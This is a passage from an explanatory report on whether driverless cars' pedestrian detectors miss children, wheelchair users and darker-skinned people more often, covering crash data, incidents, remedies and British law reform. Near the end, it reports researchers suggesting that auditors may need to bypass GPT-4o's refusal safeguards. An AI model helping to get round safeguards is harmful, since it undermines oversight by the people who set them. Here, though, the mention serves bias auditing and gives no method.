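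A shared policy is also easier to examine. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes depend directly on it rather than on interactions among many systems. To find out how a city's drivers treat wheelchair users, researchers have to stage hundreds of crossings, and the results apply only to the drivers who passed. With a fleet, they can test one copy of the software on matched scenes, and the results apply to every car with the same version and sensors. If they find a fault, a single update can correct it in all those cars. Liu also accepts that discrimination may be easier to correct when it comes from hand-written code, but does not say the same of learned behaviour.

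Variety also has disadvantages. Lim and Taeihagh warn that if manufacturers program different safety preferences, road users may misjudge what a car will do, and collisions could increase. This counts against Liu's suggestion that it may be necessary to stop companies' software from becoming too similar. Liu also considers adding randomness to the cars' decisions but calls this lazy, because it would move the problem without addressing the cause.

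A fleet could have some variety inside each car. Hedden and Raghavan describe combining several algorithms into one, though they are unsure how practical this is. An AV might run three separately trained detectors and slow down if any of them found a person. If each detector independently missed 10% of people, all three would miss the same person 0.1% of the time. Shared weaknesses would make the real figure higher. The car would also slow down for more false alarms than it would with one detector.

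The weakness in the case for a single policy is that updates can also introduce faults. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon improved its sentiment classifier for text. On one dataset, the error rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the new version corrected 78 texts that the old version and two competing systems had all got wrong. But it also made new errors on 78 texts that both competitors were already getting wrong, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong did not change. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, cases that every system had got wrong made up 27% of the errors a company could have fixed but only about 10% of the gains.

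A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first, but a small trial may not reveal harm to a small group, because the overall miss rate would barely change. Even if the company counted wheelchair users separately, a rise from 5 misses to 10 among 100 of them could be due to chance.

Toups and colleagues add that individual companies often cannot observe how other companies' systems treat the same person, and that none of them is responsible for the combined result. An AV company that measures its cars' failures to detect people can correct them across its fleet. But it cannot tell from its own logs whether a competitor's cars miss the same people, so only someone with data from both companies could identify the people both fleets miss.

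## Does a detection gap become an injury gap?

A detector can miss a child in one image without putting that child in danger. The cameras take many images a second, other sensors may detect the child, and the car may be moving slowly enough to stop in time even after a late detection. Whether children suffer more injuries depends on how long the misses last and what the rest of the car does in the meantime.

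### Ten images in a row

The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. Suppose a car takes ten images in the last second in which it can still brake, and that each miss is independent of the others. The chances that it misses a child and an adult in all ten are

$$0.439^{10} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}800} \qquad\qquad 0.238^{10} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}700{,}000}$$

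Both risks are small, but the child's is now about 460 times the adult's, compared with 1.8 times in a single image. If the misses are perfectly correlated instead, a detector that misses someone once misses them every time, and the miss rates stay at 44% for the child and 24% for the adult.

Real misses fall between these extremes. Consecutive images show the same person in the same coat and light, so whatever caused one miss will often cause the next. But people move, and they appear larger in the image as the car approaches. The table shows what happens if the detector never finds certain people and its other misses are independent.

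| Share of misses that are persistent | Children missed in all ten images | Adults missed in all ten images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.00006% |
| One in ten | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Half | 22% | 12% |
| All | 43.9% | 23.8% |

Even when only one miss in ten is persistent, persistent misses account for nearly all the risk that a person goes undetected in all ten images. The persistent share could differ between groups. If it were a tenth for adults and half for children, a child would be about nine times as likely as an adult to be missed in all ten. Tests on unconnected photographs can't measure this share. The failure rates used here are not realistic for a commercial car.

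### Tracking, lidar and unknown objects

A tracker links detections from successive images, so the car does not lose track of a person whom the detector briefly misses. But trackers often wait for several detections before they treat an object as real. This filters out false alarms and delays the response to people whom the detector finds only intermittently. If a tracker needs three detections in a row, and misses are independent, it takes 10.6 images on average to confirm a child and 5.3 to confirm an adult. At ten images a second, the car reacts to the child about half a second later than to the adult.

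Lidar and radar can fill some of the gaps because both work in the dark. Radar also works in fog, though a small body reflects it weakly. Many cars will brake for a solid object in their path even if the software cannot identify it. This helps less with a child still on the kerb, because the software has no basis for predicting that an unidentified object will run into the road. Neither sensor can reliably detect a child completely hidden behind a parked van. Maps also help by marking crossings and school zones, where the car can slow down before it detects anyone.

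These safeguards can fail too. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board lists the crash among its completed cases in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. Each time the car's software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path again without them, and the safety driver did not prevent the crash.

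Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's also have lidar and radar. The Chinese carmaker XPeng has announced robotaxis without lidar. A camera-only car can estimate which parts of the street are occupied without identifying what is there, but if its cameras persistently miss a child, it has no other kind of sensor that could detect the child.

### The same gap at different speeds

Suppose a detector finds people once they are 50 pixels tall in the image. With the camera described earlier, it would detect an adult at 35 metres and a child 1.1 metres tall at 22 metres. In the table, the brakes are assumed to engage half a second after detection and slow the car at 7 metres per second squared.

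| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Outcome for the adult | Outcome for the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | Car stops in time | Car stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | Car stops in time | Car stops with about a metre to spare |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | Car stops in time | Car hits the child at about 33 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | Car hits the adult at about 18 km/h | Car hits the child at about 52 km/h |

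The 13-metre difference in detection distance does no harm at 30 km/h, but at 60 km/h the car hits the child but not the adult. Estimating injuries from a detector's miss rates therefore requires knowing the car's speed, its other sensors and its braking. That means measuring the complete system, for example by comparing how far away a car first reliably detects children and adults, and how fast it is still going when it reaches them.

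### How often do driverless cars injure pedestrians?

The newest figures come from Waymo's assessment of its own cars, which it says drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance, so its cars had 93% fewer. Seven is a small count, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 14, but even 14 would be 84% below the estimate for human drivers.

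Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the federal government with police records of human crashes in the same counties. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, but does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could.

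An independent study found a similar improvement in crashes overall but provided little evidence about pedestrians. In *Rise of the machines*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless cars' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Only one involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more.

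Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found only 0.08 pedestrian crashes of any severity per million miles. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference, and its weighting towards busier districts probably explains much of the rest. At the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's seven would be a reduction of about 69%. The comparison is rough because the definitions and years differ, but it shows an improvement under either benchmark, with a size that depends heavily on which one is used.

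Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates, and there is no good evidence on whether camera-only fleets injure pedestrians more often than fleets with lidar. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. This method covers every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

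### Who are the injured pedestrians?

No company or regulator appears to publish injury figures for driverless cars by the age, race or disability of the people struck. Waymo counts pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately but does not divide pedestrians further, and neither do Teoh and colleagues.

Federal crash reports cannot show whether a detection gap becomes an injury gap, because they record the worst injury in a crash but have no field for the age, race or disability of the person struck. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report from July 2026. A human driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach knocked over a cyclist, whose bicycle then hit a stationary Waymo car. The report gives the directions of travel and the points of contact, but describes the seriously injured person only as a cyclist. A raw count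 of injuries would include this crash even though the Waymo had already stopped, so such a count is a poor measure of detection.

Researchers could search the written descriptions for words such as "child" or "wheelchair", but they would miss cases. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions. Jang used a language model to extract facts from the descriptions and compared the results with the reports' other fields. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the description never mentioned it, so companies may well leave out other details, such as a pedestrian's age.

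The companies' wording can also affect who appears to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the language model classified only seven of them that way. Jang had instructed it to rely on the points of contact, but its answers still tended to follow the company's account.

Police reports usually include a pedestrian's age and sex, and Waymo already requests these reports for crashes with serious injuries. Waymo also publishes the location of crashes and, for most of them, the ZIP code, which would let researchers compare neighbourhoods. However, a ZIP code is a poor proxy for the race of the person struck, because people also walk outside their own neighbourhoods.

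### A child in Santa Monica

The best-documented recent collision with a child happened on 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then hurried across the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

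The NTSB has not stated when the car detected her. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also says an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed.

If Waymo's figures are right, small differences in timing or speed would have changed the outcome. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 3.6 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers 3.8 metres in half a second, so if the brakes had engaged half a second later, the car would have hit her without slowing down. If it had been travelling at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped just short of her. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres before it.

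The choice of speed may therefore have mattered as much as the detector. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a defect investigation five days after the collision. The investigation will examine whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time and how it responded after the impact, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

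### Incidents without a collision

When a car stops in time, it is harder to establish whether it would have hit a child. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a disputed incident in San Francisco on 28 August 2026. A two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street with her father, Ben Fisher, as a Waymo began to move away from a stop sign. Fisher rushed forward with her pushchair to block the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes it could easily have killed her. Waymo says the car had already stopped before he stepped in. Fisher and Waymo agree that the car detected the father and daughter, and Fisher says it signalled that it was yielding. They disagree about whether it would have stopped without him.

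A car that responds wrongly to school buses puts children at particular risk, even if its pedestrian detector works equally well for everyone. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. There was no crash, but this was one of several such violations of Texas law that the NTSB has been monitoring. Waymo had recalled its software in 2025 to correct how it responded to school buses, but in November NHTSA was asking whether the recall had worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

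These incidents can't show that the cars are more dangerous to children than to adults. Nobody knows how many children and adults the cars passed safely, or how often an adult ran out from between parked cars in the same way. Reporters and regulators also pay more attention when a child is involved, so publicised incidents would involve many children even if the cars treated everyone alike. In response to the IIHS study, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety officials, argued in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) for judging these cars by data from millions of miles instead of isolated incidents. This is good advice for overall safety, but data without ages or disabilities can't reveal a difference between groups, however many miles they cover.

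### The human baseline

Human drivers also harm some groups more than others. Raifman and Choma (2022), in *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*, estimated that Black Americans are more than twice as likely as White Americans to die in traffic per mile walked. Native Americans have the highest pedestrian death rate per capita. The reasons probably include drivers' behaviour and wider, faster roads in some neighbourhoods.

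Drivers killed about 7,500 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, or roughly 2.3 per 100,000 people. The rate was about 0.3 for children under 15 and about 2.5 for people aged 65 and over. Children have a low death rate even though they are small and hard to notice, partly because they spend less time near fast traffic without an adult. Older people are more likely than younger people to die from the same impact. Death rates therefore reflect exposure and frailty as well as how well drivers notice people.

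Official data on disability are so incomplete that Kraemer and Benton (2015) combined federal crash records with news reports for *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*. They estimated that, between 2006 and 2012, wheelchair users were 36% more likely than the overall population to die as pedestrians. In about three-quarters of the fatal crashes, there was no sign the driver had tried to avoid the collision.

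### Safer for everyone, or equally safe?

A fleet can reduce injuries in every group without reducing them equally. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people in one group and 200 in another group of the same size, and a fleet replaces all of them:

| Drivers | Injuries in group A | Injuries in group B | B's risk relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Fleet that prevents 90% in both groups | 10 | 20 | 2 |
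| Fleet that detects group B less well | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Fleet that is equally safe for both | 10 | 10 | 1 |

All three fleets make both groups much safer than human drivers do. Someone in group B could still object to the fleet that doubles their relative risk, especially if the company could have trained a better detector at little cost.

Waymo's results are some evidence that large demographic groups of pedestrians are safer around its cars than around human drivers. If children made up 10% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, about nine of the 93 expected crashes would involve a child. Even if all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had injured children, that would be slightly fewer than expected. With the lower benchmark of 23 crashes, only two or three would be expected to involve a child, so the comparison would not show that children are safer. It also cannot show this for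 small groups. If wheelchair users made up 1% of injured pedestrians, only about one crash involving them would be expected even with the higher benchmark.

### How many injuries would reveal a twofold difference?

Let $p_0$ be the share of a fleet's pedestrian injuries that a group would suffer if the fleet were equally safe for everyone, after allowing for how often its cars encounter the group. If the group's risk is actually twice as high as other people's, its share rises to

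$$p_1 = \frac{2p_0}{1+p_0}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of injuries needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Waymo had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, so the injuries can be converted into miles if each crash injures one pedestrian:

| Group's expected share of injuries | Injuries needed | Miles needed at Waymo's rate |
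|---|---|---|
| 50% (such as women) | 70 | 2.7 billion |
| 10% (perhaps children) | 125 | 4.8 billion |
| 1% (perhaps wheelchair users) | 1,000 | 39 billion |

Waymo would have to drive about ten times as far as it had by June 2026 to detect a twofold difference between men and women, and well over a hundred times as far for a group that makes up 1% of injuries. With seven injuries, a difference between two equally large groups would be statistically significant only if all seven fell in the same group. If one group's risk were twice the other's, all seven would fall in the same group about 6% of the time.

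These estimates assume that someone records which group each injured person belongs to, and that researchers know how often the cars encounter each group. A safer fleet also has to drive farther before there are enough injuries to compare groups. At the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, human drivers would injure 125 pedestrians in about 365 million miles, while Waymo's cars would take 4.8 billion miles to injure that many.

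## Can the bias be corrected, and at what cost?

Without waiting for billions of miles of crash data, developers can start correcting a detector that misses some groups of people more often than others. They can change its training images, how training counts errors, the car's sensors, or the confidence score at which the car reacts. Researchers have narrowed gaps between groups with several of these changes, sometimes while improving detection for everyone. In these experiments, the gap between children and adults has shrunk but not closed.

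### Collecting the missing people

The obvious remedy for scarce data is to collect more. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) presents BGVP, a dataset with boxes around 1,646 children, 815 older people, 942 disabled people and 2,529 others. Children make up 28% of these people, compared with 3% in the four test sets that Li and colleagues counted. But BGVP has only 2,000 images, 196 of them for testing. If disabled people are spread evenly through the dataset, about 92 appear in the test images, and a miss rate of 26% would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

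Some evidence suggests that the mix of people in training data affects bias. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained face detectors with one ethnic group left out at a time. Leaving out Black people's faces increased the disparity between groups the most. This result may not carry over to detecting whole bodies on a street, and removing a group from training is different from adding one.

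Labelling by hand is slow, so some researchers use self-training, in which a detector draws boxes on unlabelled photographs and a new detector trains on those boxes as if they were correct. Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, labelled 3.5 million images this way. Training on them cut miss rates by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for older people, so the people who probably needed help most gained least. In a follow-up, *Age Should Not Matter* (2022), children gained more than adults. Their miss rate fell by up to 3.9 points, compared with up to 0.4 for adults, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 6.2–9.2 points, depending on the training settings, to 4.2–5.8. Self-training is limited because a detector cannot label the people it fails to detect.

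The follow-up also tested whether simply adding more images of children would help, using mirror images of the children already in the training data. With two of three training settings, the miss rate for adults fell but the rate for children did not change. *Age Should Not Matter* concludes that the shortage of children in the data need not be considered. That goes too far, because mirroring adds no new children. The experiment shows that mirrored images are a poor substitute for images of other children, but it did not test whether those would help.

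Synthetic images can add people whom camera cars rarely pass to the training data. For *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang (2017) collected about 1,000 real photographs of dangerous situations, such as children playing in the street. These were too few to train on, so Huang generated a huge number of artificial ones with a game engine and used a second model to select the most realistic. *WheelPose* (2024) applies the idea to pose estimation, which locates a person's joints. A standard model had placed one wheelchair user's shins on their hand and failed to detect a wheelchair dancer. Training with synthetic images of wheelchair users improved the results.

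Developers could generate many synthetic images of Treviranus's friend Adam rolling backwards in his wheelchair, but only if they thought to include him. *t-RAIN* (2023), which uses synthetic images to make models more robust to weather, lists cost and realism among the limitations of such images. If every wheelchair user in the training data is computer-generated, a detector may learn to recognise the rendering instead of the wheelchair.

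### Changing how training counts errors

Developers can also make a detector's errors on a small group count for more. If $\ell_i$ is the error on person $i$, a reweighted loss is

$$L = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{walkers}} \ell_i \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wheelchair users}} \ell_i$$

With $\alpha = 1$, everyone counts equally. Take the two imaginary models from earlier, of which A missed fewer walkers and B far fewer wheelchair users. Counting each miss as an error of 1, with walkers first in each sum, gives:

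| Weight $\alpha$ | Loss of model A | Loss of model B | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 + 120 = 605 | 582 + 30 = 612 | A |
| 2 | 485 + 240 = 725 | 582 + 60 = 642 | B |
| 10 | 485 + 1,200 = 1,685 | 582 + 300 = 882 | B |

Doubling the weight is enough to switch from A to B, after which 90 fewer wheelchair users and 97 more walkers go undetected.

Wilson and colleagues tried to correct the bias in a real detector by multiplying its training error on darker-skinned people by 2, 3, 5 or 10. A weight of 3 worked best. Under the strict rule for box overlap, the score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1, a change within the variation between training runs, and the test set had just 100 darker-skinned people. Under the usual overlap rule, the gap grew slightly, from 0.3 points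 to 0.7.

Surprisingly, the group without the extra weight improved too. One possible reason is that giving some people more weight also makes people in general count for more relative to the background. Raising the weight on a random selection of pedestrians would test this. If both groups improved just as much, the gains would have little to do with skin tone.

A very large weight may lead the model to memorise the few examples it has. Weighting one wheelchair user ten times as heavily gives a detector no information about what other wheelchair users look like.

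Another approach adds a penalty for inequality itself:

$$L = L_{\text{detection}} + \lambda G$$

$G$ measures the difference between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. In *RESFL*, $G$ reflects how much more uncertain the detector is about people of some skin tones than others. The method is for federated learning, in which several participants train on their own images and share only the changes to the model. Compared with ordinary federated training, it raised average precision from 63.8% to 66.5% and cut the gap in detection rates between skin tones from 23.6 to 19.6 percentage points. A second fairness measure, based on the ratio of the rates, got slightly worse. The method also combines the participants' updates differently, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

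### More pixels, more light, more sensors

Using higher-resolution images seems more likely to improve the detection of children than giving children more weight in training. The detector in *Age Should Not Matter* normally shrinks every image to 300 by 300 pixels. It missed fewer people with images of 600 by 600, and did very badly on children with images of 150 by 150. If the software halves an image's height before searching it, a child who was 44 pixels tall becomes only 22 pixels tall.

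Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its pixels and roughly quadruples the computation needed to process it. If processing takes a tenth of a second longer, a car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres before it reacts. Developers can limit the added computation and delay by searching only the road ahead at full resolution.

Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast before detection, because the detectors they tested did better by day. They did not test this, and their results on contrast give it weak support. The gap between children and adults was 18.1 points in the images with the highest contrast, 21.1 in the middle group and 18.3 in those with the lowest. Editing also can't restore detail the camera never recorded, and brightening a night image also brightens the noise.

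Lidar and thermal cameras add information that an ordinary camera lacks. Suppose one of these sensors finds 80% of the people whom the camera misses, whatever their age. With Faster RCNN's miss rates, the share of children missed would fall from 26% to about 5%, and the share of adults from 5% to 1%. The gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, but a child would still be five times as likely as an adult to be missed. If the second sensor were also worse at finding small people, the ratio would grow.

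Detectors that use extra sensors also need varied training data. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports that a leading detector for paired ordinary and thermal images, trained on one dataset, was unreliable on another. Such detectors tend to fit the particular places and cameras in their training data. Adding a sensor also raises the price of every car, unlike changing the training loss.

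### Braking for nothing

The cheapest remedy is to lower the confidence threshold, since this requires no new data, training or hardware. A detector produces many low-scoring boxes, some containing a half-hidden child and others a shadow, and a lower threshold accepts both. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold cut model A's misses by more than half in both groups but tripled its false alarms.

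Pedestrians get nearly all the benefit of a lower detection threshold. When the car brakes for a false alarm, passengers are thrown against their seat belts, and anyone behind the car, including cyclists, may run into it. The company also loses business if customers tire of jerky rides. Passengers notice every needless stop but rarely learn that the car detected a pedestrian late, so the company has a commercial reason to set the threshold too high.

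A developer could lower the threshold only where it helps most. Doing so for children alone would require the software to recognise a child before it was confident that it had found a person. The developer could instead set a lower threshold for small boxes near the car, or for all boxes around schools. The car can also respond in proportion to the score, easing off at 0.3 and braking hard only at 0.6. A needless slowdown is then much less dangerous, though journeys take longer.

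### Correcting a language model

If a language model decides whether to yield, a developer can remove descriptions of people from the text before the model receives it. For example, "A woman in a headscarf is stepping off the kerb" becomes "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb". Yoldas and colleagues propose this because the models they tested tended to recommend stopping more often when the text did not describe the person. Mistral was among the exceptions. It yielded less often when the pedestrian's gender was missing, so this filter could make it less likely to yield.

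Some descriptions also matter for safety. A car should probably give more room to a child, who may run, and more time to someone with a walking frame. A good filter would have to delete "elderly" but keep "walking slowly", and it would also have to remove proxies such as the headscarf. Filtering descriptions does not help if the model works directly from the image.

Their other proposal is activation steering, which changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Engineers can record these for many pairs of texts that differ only in, say, the pedestrian's gender. The average difference between the pairs gives a direction, $v$, that stands for that trait inside the model. During driving, the software shifts the activations $h$ along it:

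$$h' = h - c\,v$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the correction. If $c$ is too small, the bias remains, and if it is too large, the model may lose other information that overlaps with $v$, such as the person's height. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model over the internet usually can't do it.

Yoldas and colleagues tested neither remedy but call for research on both. Researchers could use FairYield to test each one by giving a model the same scenes before and after the correction. A successful correction would reduce the difference between groups without lowering the overall yield rate.

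### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Li and colleagues argue that fairness and accuracy can improve together, relying mainly on a comparison of day with night. Daylight gives every detector more information, whereas a developer chooses between versions of a detector that work with the same images, computing power and amount of light. Better conditions can improve both accuracy and fairness even if there is a trade-off between them within each condition.

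Evidence about that choice has to come from changing a single model. *FAIR-SIGHT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) compares several corrections on everyday photographs. The table shows average precision for one of the paper's four models.

| Method | People classed as Black | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.2% | 60.3% | 7.1 points |
| Training that hides race from the detector | 51.0% | 57.5% | 6.5 points |
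| Training that samples groups more evenly | 55.6% | 60.0% | 4.4 points |
| Adjusting confidence scores afterwards | 57.7% | 61.0% | 3.3 points |

Hiding race narrowed the gap between groups by making the detector worse for everyone. Sampling the groups evenly worked much better, improving detection by 2.4 points for one group and reducing it by 0.3 points for the other. These figures are rough because software estimated each person's race from their face.

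The researchers' own method, in the last row, has the best results but would be hard to use in a car. It scores each new image partly by how far the detector's output is from the correct answer, which a car on the road doesn't have. The car would also need to know each pedestrian's race as it drove.

*RESFL* varied the weight on its fairness penalty within one model. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 increased average precision from 60.6% to 62.5% and cut the gap in detection rates from 34.6 points to 26.3. Raising it again, to 1, narrowed the gap by only about one more point and lowered precision to 59.5%. This would be expected if a detector that nobody has tuned for fairness can at first be made fairer without losing precision, but further improvements reduce it. The evidence is shaky, however, because one combination of weights appears twice in the results, with a precision of 62.5%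 once and 58.4% the other time.

Developers should first consider how many children a pedestrian detector misses, and only then how that compares with adults. The gap between the two groups is a bad target on its own, because a correction that helps both can still be worth making even if it helps adults more.

### Measuring bias takes personal data

Most of these remedies, and any test of whether they worked, require someone to record which people are children, disabled or darker-skinned. Brandão points out that street images in which people's age and sex are recognisable raise privacy problems, and that some countries restrict photographing children. He therefore suggests that changing the algorithm may be preferable to collecting more data. This does not fully avoid the problem, because a developer cannot give more weight to errors on children without knowing which boxes in the images contain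 children. Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene also warn in *Landscape Summary*, a review for a British government advisory body, that data protection law may limit the use of personal data to reduce bias.

Technical privacy protections can make the bias worse. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that nobody can work out from the finished model whether a particular person's picture was used. In the *RESFL* experiments, strong noise lowered the ordinary federated detector's average precision from 63.8% to 46.1% and widened the gap between skin tones from 23.6 to 28.8 points. The noise is most effective at hiding rare patterns, such as the appearance of a small group.

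*RESFL* keeps skin-tone labels with the participant who owns the images. A version that trains without any labels reportedly kept over 90% of the improvement in fairness and privacy. This would let a company correct its detector without labelling its whole archive, but the company would still need a labelled test set to check whether the correction worked. Using paid volunteers who agree to the labelling, like those filmed with wheelchairs and canes in Montreal, avoids much of the privacy problem, but only for small samples.

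Safeguards in general-purpose models cause a similar conflict. GPT-4o refused to profile pedestrians, which excluded it from the image test. Yoldas and colleagues suggest that auditors may have to bypass such safeguards. Auditors who label the images themselves may not need to, since the model then only has to decide whether the car should stop.

### Offsetting one bias with another

Reweighting, oversampling and lower thresholds all deliberately make a system depart from a statistical standard. Danks and London argue that this can be the right response when a bias cannot be removed at its source, because a second bias can cancel the first. In their terms, the developer gives up statistical neutrality in one part of the system to meet a moral standard in the system as a whole.

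A correction works only while it matches the bias it offsets. Suppose a detector scores wheelchair users 0.1 too low, and engineers add 0.1 to the score of anything shaped like a wheelchair. Later, the company retrains the detector on better data and the original fault disappears. If the correction is still there, cars will brake for empty wheelchairs and shopping trolleys. But if an engineer mistakes the extra 0.1 for an error and deletes it while the fault remains, the detector will again score wheelchair users too low. Developers therefore need to record what each correction is for and check it whenever the detector changes.

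### Fairness as a design requirement

Adegoke (2024), in *How Engineers Can Prevent Bias in AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes building fairness into quality function deployment, a method engineers already use to turn customers' needs into design targets. Engineers list the needs, such as safety, comfort and price, and score how strongly each part of the car affects each one. Adegoke would give the camera a 10 out of 10 for fairness, because it has to capture dark skin as well as light skin. If a cheaper camera failed to do so, engineers would then reject it early in the design, before the company had built everything else around it.

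The method records the needs of customers, so someone would have to add those of pedestrians. Adegoke also expects the parts that steer and brake to have little to do with fairness. But if a detector finds children later than adults, a half-second delay in the brakes can make the car hit a child where it would still have stopped in time for an adult. A requirement for the whole car would cover this, for example that it must stop for a child-sized dummy wherever it would stop for an adult-sized one.

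A software update can make a system that met the requirement fail it, so the system needs retesting before each release. A company can run the old and new versions on the same labelled images and count misses separately for each group. Using the same images makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 wheelchair users and the new one misses 70. If these were two separate samples, the difference could be due to chance. But suppose the images were the same, and the new version missed 30 people whom the old one found and found 10 whom the old one missed. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split that uneven would arise less than 1% of the time.

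The company also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. A rule that no group may get worse protects small groups, but it could block an update that prevents many injuries because of a trivial loss elsewhere. It is more practical to limit how much worse any group may get and make a named person responsible for exceptions. The company also needs to replace the test images periodically, because engineers who keep choosing whichever version does best on the same thousand wheelchair users will end up with a detector that works better for those people than for other wheelchair users.

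## What do laws and safety rules require?

No law in force in Britain, the European Union or the United States appears to require companies to show that their driverless cars detect children as reliably as adults, or wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot. None appears to require them to publish such results either. An injured pedestrian can usually claim compensation for the injury, but not for having been at greater risk than other people. Britain may be the first to introduce such requirements, because its government is still writing the principles it will use to judge autonomous vehicles.

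### What British law reformers wanted

In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on AVs. They warned that the cars could be safer overall but still shift risk from their occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. They considered this a particular concern if it disadvantaged people because of their race, sex, age or disability.

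A safety test can itself cause bias. American regulators attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to airbags. The main reason for the deaths was that the bags had to inflate with enough force to protect an adult man without a seat belt, which endangered children and small women.

The Law Commissions asked how regulators could prevent something similar with AVs. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wanted evidence that the cars could identify people of all ethnicities in different daylight conditions, people in robes or skirts, and people in different kinds of wheelchair. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA suggested a shared database of test scenarios, which could include religious clothing and how people with guide dogs cross a road.

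The Commissions proposed that the company responsible for a car's driving should submit an equality impact assessment with its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the car is safe. They also suggested that the government's safety standard could include measurements to check that disabled people were at no greater risk than before.

Participants at the 2019 workshop in York had been more cautious about telling developers what to do. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, they thought rules about training data could stifle innovation and might even make cars less fair. They preferred to set expectations for how the car behaves and to test whether, for example, it recognises wheelchair users as pedestrians. This approach would leave developers free to choose their own methods, but it only works if somebody carries out the tests. Participants also recommended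 that the government look into providing test data that represent people with protected characteristics.

### What the British principles say

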